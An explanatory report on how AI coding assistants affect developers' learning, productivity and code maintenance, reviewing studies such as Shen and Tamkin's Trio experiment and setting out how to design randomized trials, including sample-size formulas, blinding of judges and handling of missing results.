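A developer who lets AI do unfamiliar work may finish without understanding it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this with 52 programmers who used Python at least weekly but had never used Trio, a library for programs that do several things at once. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, describes them as mostly junior, although more than half had been coding for at least seven years.

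Participants had up to 35 minutes for two short tasks. Half, chosen at random, could use a chat assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could write the whole solution if asked. All participants then took a quiz without AI.

The AI group took about 23 minutes on average and the group without AI about 25, a difference that could be due to chance. The design may have hidden some of the time AI would normally save. Four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with AI finished it. In an earlier pilot, the AI group was clearly faster, but people without AI often got stuck on basic Python, so Shen and Tamkin added hints for the main trial.

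The AI group did clearly worse on the quiz, averaging 50% against 67% for the group without AI, according to Anthropic. Anthropic calls this "17% lower", but the difference is 17 percentage points, or about a quarter fewer marks. The paper reports a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. People without AI had met more errors during the tasks and had to solve them alone, which probably helped them learn.

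Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

| How they used AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then let AI write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked AI to find or fix errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
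| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had AI write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The 12 people in the last three rows averaged 69%, about the same as the group without AI, while the 12 in the first three averaged 33%. Participants chose how to use AI, and people who ask good questions might have done well anyway, so these averages don't show that asking for explanations prevents the harm to learning. The 69% also covers only the better half of the AI group, while the average for the group without AI covers everyone in it, and the 86% comes from only two people.

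Experiments outside programming also suggest that learning depends on whether the learner or the AI does the practising. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial with about a thousand high-school mathematics students. Those with a basic GPT-4 tutor did 48% better on practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse on a later unaided exam. In another trial, 968 people practised empathic communication themselves while an AI assessed and guided them, and their skills improved considerably.

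Participants took the Trio quiz right after the tasks, which they had been told to do as fast as they could. The quiz doesn't show whether the AI group would have caught up after a month of using the library. Someone who needs Trio only once may also lose little by not learning it. But almost every later project will require a beginner to find errors, including projects where AI writes the code.

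### What newer agents may change

Nobody seems to have repeated either the maintenance experiment or the Trio experiment with current agents. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more than their chat assistant did, because people can skip even working out what to ask. That is plausible, but they did not test it.

Some evidence on maintenance comes from newer tools. At the company that ordered a doubling of output, He and colleagues found that reverted changes became no more common. However, the steepest rise in AI-written pull requests came only after November 2025, which left little time for slow problems to appear. More generally, *Vibe Coding* notes that researchers have rarely checked whether early claims about AI hold over a longer period.

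Agents could also make technical debt easier to manage. The second group of developers in the recipe experiment had to work by hand, but in late 2026 many developers would give the next change to an agent. Agents may have less trouble with code that people find tiresome to follow, and He and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that complexity scores designed for human-written code may not suit AI-written code. Agents can also clean up old code. Faros found that the ratio of deleted to added lines rose by 861% as AI use grew, but it can't tell from its data whether developers were throwing away poor AI code or replacing old code that they had never had time to fix.

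Some of the burden falls on reviewers before a change merges. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners with code review experience. Most did not object to AI-written pull requests as such, but they wanted a clear reason for the change, evidence of testing, and a person who would answer questions and look after the code later. When these are missing, reviewers are left with work that Rahman and colleagues call "reviewability debt".

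Encouragingly for newcomers, the survey's respondents cared more about how a new contributor took part in the review than about the reputation on their profile. But these are stated attitudes, and practice may be harsher. Rahman and colleagues cite a study of 294 repositories in which the merge rate for one-time contributors' pull requests was about 18% below what researchers would have expected without the pressure from AI-generated contributions. Beginners contributing to such a project will have a better chance if they can explain their change, which is harder if AI wrote it and they never asked how it works.

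## What a reliable measurement would need

Averaging the results of conflicting studies on AI-assisted programming doesn't work well yet, because researchers have measured different things in very different settings.

### Why an average says little

*Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026) reviewed 45 papers on how AI assistants affect developers and found 187 different measures. A typical paper used only five. Researchers measured even "task completion time" in different ways. Some timed people, some asked them to rate whether they had been faster, and others relied on interviews. The reviewers could often compare only whether tasks got faster or slower, not by how much.

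They therefore counted directions. The 27 papers that were explicitly about productivity contained 167 results, which the table divides in two ways. (It leaves out 37 results that gave the shares of people who answered one way or another.)

| Kind of result | Number | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' perceptions | 90 | 71% | 7% |
| Objective measures | 77 | 55% | 14% |
| Tendencies described without a statistical test | 54 | 81% | 13% |
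| Statistically tested results | 76 | 54% | 13% |

Opinions were more favourable than objective measurements, and part of the gap may come from how researchers word their questions. If a survey asks whether people agree that AI improved their productivity, those it slowed down and those it didn't affect will both disagree. Counting how many results were positive or negative treats a 2% gain the same as a 50% gain, and gives a paper with ten results ten times the weight of a paper with one.

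Wittig and colleagues also found that the papers discussed 44 outside influences, such as a developer's experience or the difficulty of the task. But 21 of these appeared only in METR's first trial, and the typical paper discussed one. When two papers disagree, readers often can't tell whether the tools, the people or the tasks caused the difference.

Maier and colleagues calculated an average productivity gain of 0.33 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.58, from the 14 of their 23 studies that measured productivity. If results follow a bell curve, a typical developer with AI would do better than about 63% of developers without it.

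That interval describes only the average effect. The researchers attribute 99% of the variation between results to real differences between the studies rather than chance. A rough calculation from their figures suggests that the true effect in a new setting could be anywhere from a loss of 0.6 standard deviations to a gain of 1.3, so a company that knows only the average can't be confident that AI will help its own developers.

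The average also didn't rise as the researchers added newer studies, and they suggest that better models may not be the main source of gains. This is weak evidence because a running average includes all the older studies and so changes slowly. Their search ended in December 2025, and six of the 14 productivity studies used GitHub Copilot, so the result is of little use for judging the agents of 2026.

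The measured benefit of learning to program with AI can depend on whether the exam allows AI. Ten studies compared the exam results of students who had learned programming with and without it. The AI group scored 0.76 standard deviations higher when it could also use AI in the exam, but 0.06 lower, which is practically no difference, when nobody could.

### What time savings leave out

The survey in *Beyond the Commit* came from the bank BNY Mellon and drew 2,989 responses about GitHub Copilot, though the paper also gives the number as 2,898. Satisfaction and time saved had a correlation of only 0.34, so each accounts for about 12% of the variation in the other. More than 100 engineers said that Copilot saved them over two hours a week but were neutral about it or dissatisfied with it.

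The lowest answer option was no time savings, so an engineer whom Copilot had slowed down could not report the slowdown. The highest was two hours or more, so savings of two hours and fifteen hours were recorded the same way.

To find out what else mattered, the researchers interviewed 11 developers and managers. They identified six factors:

- whether developers can solve problems without asking others
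- how frustrating and mentally tiring the work is
- how quickly and how well they finish tasks
- how easy their code is to review
- whether they gain technical expertise
- whether they feel that the work is their own

The last two rarely appear in earlier studies, but they can affect later work. One developer explained that if you wrote most of the code, you know where to look when something goes wrong. Eleven people at one bank can't show how common such concerns are, but their answers are a good guide to what a study that only timed tasks could miss.

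### Choosing the question

Suppose a company with 400 developers, in 50 teams of eight, wants to know whether a new agent is worth buying. It could ask three different questions:

- **Time:** how much faster do developers finish a given set of tasks?
- **Value:** how much more useful work do they do when they can choose their tasks?
- **Firm output:** how much more finished software does the company deliver, once colleagues have reviewed and tested the code?

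A good answer to one is not an answer to the others, since faster coding may only lengthen the queue for review.

The company should then choose one main measure before it collects any data. If it tests five unrelated measures of a useless tool at the usual 5% threshold, it has a 23% chance of finding at least one "significant" effect. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a list of 33 recommendations, advises researchers to publicly register the main measure and the analysis in advance. Nobody has tested whether following the whole list improves research, but much of it comes from long practice in medicine and psychology.

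The company also has to decide what to compare the agent with. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 people who had run studies of how AI affects human performance, most of them randomized trials. Some had given the comparison group only web search, while others had provided human experts or other software. One interviewee pointed out that programmers had a form of autocomplete before Copilot.

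By late 2026, the most useful test for a company may be to compare a new AI tool with those its developers already have. Fewer developers would refuse to take part, because nobody would have to give up AI. But the result would apply only to replacing one tool with another. A new agent that saves 10% compared with an old one might save much more, or nothing, compared with working by hand.

### Tasks, people, teams or dates

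Chance can decide who or what gets the agent in several ways.

| What researchers randomize | Main advantage | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Each developer works both ways, so fast and slow developers don't distort the comparison | Developers may hold back tasks they want to do with AI |
| People | Developers can settle into one way of working and choose tasks freely | More people may refuse, and colleagues can affect each other's results |
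| Teams | The study includes effects on review and teamwork within the team | It needs many teams |
| Date of access | Everyone gets the tool eventually | The comparison ends when the last group gets it |

Suppose the company gives the agent to randomly chosen developers, and they submit twice as many pull requests. Colleagues without the agent have to review the extra pull requests and so finish less of their own work. The agent would then look better than it is, because it slowed the comparison group. Randomizing whole teams instead of individual developers avoids most of this bias if people mainly review code within their own team.

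Companies often introduce products in stages, and one researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed recommended using these rollouts to measure a tool's effects. A company that chooses the order at random gets a randomized trial with little extra effort, but if managers give the tool to the keenest teams first, existing differences between teams could be mistaken for effects of the tool. Cui and colleagues randomized the access dates at one of their three companies, but everyone there had access within weeks, which left little time for a comparison.

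### Fixing the tasks without letting people choose the easy ones

Becker and colleagues defined each task before randomly assigning whether developers could use AI on it, which keeps AI from changing what counts as one task. Developers can still leave tasks out of the study, as happened in METR's repeat trial.

Researchers could instead draw tasks at random from a project's list of open issues. That would take the choice away from the developer, but it would miss unlisted work. About half of the tasks in METR's first trial were not formally on the projects' lists. As a compromise, developers could list everything they expect to do in the next two weeks, with a forecast for each task, and researchers could draw from that list. Even if some tasks were unsuitable, the forecasts would show how they differed from the rest.

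### What to do about missing results

Some people will ignore their assignment, but the main analysis should still count them in the group to which they were randomly assigned. If a developer uses an agent on a difficult task that was supposed to be done by hand, and the researchers move that task to the AI group or drop it, the remaining tasks in the group without AI will be easier on average than those originally assigned to it. Counting the task as assigned keeps the groups comparable, although the estimate then describes the effect of having access to AI rather than using it, as it did when developers at Microsoft were offered Copilot.

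Researchers can also make cheating rarer. Those interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested lending participants laptops that block AI sites, or holding an "amnesty" at the end, when they can admit to having used AI without losing their pay.

Unfinished tasks are harder to handle because they have no result. An invented example with 100 tasks in each group shows what researchers can still conclude.

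| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Finished within a day | 70 | 50 |
| Took longer | 25 | 30 |
| No result | 5 | 20 |

Among tasks with a result, developers finished 74% within a day with AI and 62.5% without it, a difference of about 11 percentage points. With the missing tasks included, the difference could be anywhere from zero to 25 points. If every missing task with AI would have taken longer than a day, and every missing task without AI less, both groups would be at 70%. In the opposite case, the figures would be 75% with AI and 50% without it.

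The true figure must lie between 0 and 25 points. This range is as wide as the two missing shares, 5% and 20%, added together, so persuading more people to finish their tasks narrows it. The method works for a share of tasks but not for an average time, because an abandoned task might have taken any number of hours.

TFD's adjustment for missing data in METR's repeat trial rests on one set of assumptions, whereas a range like this one covers every possibility.

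Such a range doesn't cover people who refuse to join the study at all. Researchers can report how many refused and ask them how they use AI, but the result still applies only to people willing to take part.

### Timing someone who runs three agents

METR's repeat trial showed how hard it is to time a task when the developer works on something else while an agent runs. If a developer uses three agents to finish three tasks in two hours, some of that time goes into switching between tasks and can't be assigned to any one of them.

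A simple solution would be to randomly assign tasks in sets of three, which the developer does either with agents or without, and to time each set as a whole. The disadvantage is that 300 tasks then give only 100 comparisons, although the total time for three tasks usually varies proportionally less than the time for one.

The study should also record what the AI costs. At the company that ordered its engineers to double their output, Claude Code cost roughly $19 per pull request in April 2026. If a developer's time costs $100 an hour, the tool has to save more than 11 minutes per pull request to pay for itself. The time from start to finish is also worth recording, because that is how long a customer waits for a repair, however little of a developer's attention it needs.

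### Judging quality fairly

A time saving is hard to interpret if code quality also differs, as some developers in METR's repeat trial said it did. Researchers should therefore set a quality standard before the study begins and require both groups' code to meet it.

Judges should not know which code was written with AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends removing identifying information, shuffling the order, and checking how well judges agree. Removing identifying information from code means deleting the signatures that agents leave in commits and any files that contain instructions for agents.

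Even then, judges may recognise AI's style. The classifier that Daniotti and colleagues trained could usually distinguish AI-written functions from human ones, and an experienced reviewer may have some of the same ability. Researchers could ask the judges to guess which code involved AI. If the judges do much better than chance, their scores may reflect their opinion of AI as well as of the code.

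Some faults appear only after months of use. A study could record which changes developers later reverse or repair. It could also randomly assign other people to make the next change, as Borg and colleagues did. Few studies run for months. Wittig and colleagues classed only six of their 45 papers as long-term, and 34 collected their data on a single occasion.

### Naming the model and repeating the study

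A study should report the model's exact version, the tool it ran in, the settings and the dates. Models change every few months, so "developers using AI" is too vague a description. One cybersecurity researcher told Paskov and colleagues that a public model had begun refusing more requests while the researcher's team was designing its experiment, and that the team could no longer get the earlier version.

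If everyone receives an update to the tool on the same day, the comparison between groups remains fair, but the result combines the effects of two versions. Researchers can avoid this by asking the provider to keep one version available until the study ends.

Researchers would then have to repeat the study for later models, which is much harder than rerunning a benchmark because it requires new participants. People also get better at using AI, so a larger gain a year later might come from the developers' improved skill rather than the model. If the provider still offered the old model, giving it to some participants in the repeat study would help separate the two effects.

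### How many tasks are enough

If researchers randomize tasks and compare the logarithms of the times, the number they need in each group is about

*n* = 16 × *s*² / (ln *r*)².

Here *r* is the time with AI divided by the time without it, and *s* is the standard deviation of the log times after adjusting for anything known in advance, such as forecasts. The 16 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5% threshold.

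A reasonable value for *s* is 0.7, which means that about two-thirds of tasks take between half and twice the typical time. To detect a 20% increase in time, the researchers need

*n* = 16 × 0.7² / (ln 1.2)² = 7.84 / 0.0332 = 236 tasks in each group.

| True change in time with AI | Tasks needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 10% more | about 860 |
| 20% more | 236 |
| 20% less | 158 |
| 50% less | 17 |

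Large effects take fewer tasks to detect than small ones. If AI halved the time someone spends on ordinary tasks, that person would have a good chance of detecting the difference by flipping a coin before each of 34 tasks to decide whether to use AI. Anyone who claims a tenfold speedup on everyday work could test it in a few weeks.

METR's first trial had only about half the tasks needed to detect a 20% increase, though its times varied slightly less than in this example. By a similar calculation, it had about a 60% chance of detecting a true slowdown of 19%. Trials with odds this low or lower tend to overestimate the effects they detect, because they are more likely to reach the threshold when random variation has exaggerated the effect. This is another reason not to treat 19% as precise.

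The formula assumes a 5% significance threshold. For new claims about AI, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends 0.5%, which would raise the required sample size from 236 to nearly 400. It also warns that testing whether AI helps one group more than another takes about four times as many observations as testing whether it helps at all. This is probably one reason studies keep disagreeing about whether junior or senior developers gain more.

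#### When the tasks come from few people

The 236 tasks are enough to estimate AI's effect on the people in the study. To estimate the average effect on developers like them, the researchers also have to allow for chance in who took part. If *v* is the standard deviation of AI's effect between developers, on the same logarithmic scale, and *k* is the number of developers, then

*n* = 2*s*² / [(ln *r*)² / 8 − *v*² / *k*].

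Suppose *v* is 0.2. If AI increases time by 20% for the typical developer, about two-thirds of developers will see between no change and a 47% increase. A study with 50 developers needs about 292 tasks in each group, and one with 16 needs about 592. With nine or fewer, no number of tasks is enough, because more tasks from the same people don't show how AI affects other developers.

Randomizing people instead of tasks also raises the number, because tasks by the same person tend to be alike. If each developer does *m* tasks and the correlation between them is *c*, researchers should multiply the 236 by

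1 + (*m* − 1) × *c*.

If each developer does ten tasks, and tasks from the same developer have a correlation of 0.2, the multiplier is 2.8. The study needs about 660 tasks and 66 developers in each group, which the company with 400 developers could manage. If the company instead randomizes teams of eight, and tasks from the same team have a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 8.9. It would then need 27 teams in each group, or 54 in all, but it has only 50.

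Measuring quality takes even more data than measuring time. Suppose 5% of changes made without AI later need repair, compared with 8% of those made with it. Detecting that difference would take about 1,080 changes in each group, even if every change came from a different person, so a trial with 246 tasks could easily miss it.

### METR's six alternatives

After its repeat trial ran into trouble, METR listed six other ways to study AI's effect on developers. Three are experiments, and each solves only part of the problem.

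More people would probably join and follow the rules if experiments were shorter and more intensive, possibly with higher pay. Giving up AI for three days is easier than giving it up for half of one's work over several months. The cost is manageable, since 472 two-hour tasks at the original $150 an hour would cost about $142,000. But a few days is too short to find out whether the code becomes hard to maintain.

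Giving everyone the same fixed task prevents people from withholding the tasks that suit AI, and makes it easier to repeat the study with a new model. But it is less realistic, because participants usually have to work in unfamiliar code. That may be one reason laboratory experiments have found larger gains than studies of ordinary work.

Randomly assigning each developer to use AI for all tasks or none also removes the reason to withhold particular tasks. METR acknowledges that this design would lead more developers to refuse to take part and make effects harder to detect. It suits a company introducing a new tool better than a group of volunteers who already use AI every day.

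The other three proposals are not trials of AI's effect on people, and they have the usual weaknesses of telemetry, self-reports and benchmarks. Each is still useful. Observational data can show how AI use is changing. For example, METR mentions that Claude Code wrote about 4% of GitHub commits in early 2026. Questionnaires can be used to ask people about value and why they refused to take part in a trial. Tests of agents working alone are the easiest to repeat with each new model.

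The best way to measure speed is probably to combine the first two in a short, well-paid experiment on several fixed tasks. Some of the tasks should come from large existing programs, and some of the participants should already know those programs. None of the six is well suited to measuring a firm's output. Introducing AI tools in stages, in random order, seems better for that.

### Requirements that conflict

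No single study can meet all of these requirements. Fixing the tasks gives a clean measure of time but misses part of the value gain. Letting people choose their own tasks captures that part, but then the two groups are no longer doing the same work.

Realism also conflicts with control. Paskov and colleagues point out that longer studies in ordinary workplaces give participants more chances to share what they learn from AI or to use it when they shouldn't. The model is more likely to change before the study ends, too. A two-hour experiment in a supervised room avoids most of these problems, but few people work under those conditions.

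Reviewers who judge code quality blind, without knowing who wrote the code, can't ask the developer to explain it, so their reviews won't show whether the developer understands it. Researchers would have to test that separately, perhaps by asking each developer to find a fault in their own code a month later.

The hardest part is following code for long enough and still getting a result while it matters. If the company gives the agent to half of its teams for six months and follows their code for another six, it will have maintenance results only after a year, when the agent is probably out of date. It could publish the time savings early and the maintenance results later, and run a short fixed-task experiment with each new model in between. These experiments would show whether the speed gain was changing, but the company would still have to guess whether the newest model's code would be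 as easy to maintain as the old one's.
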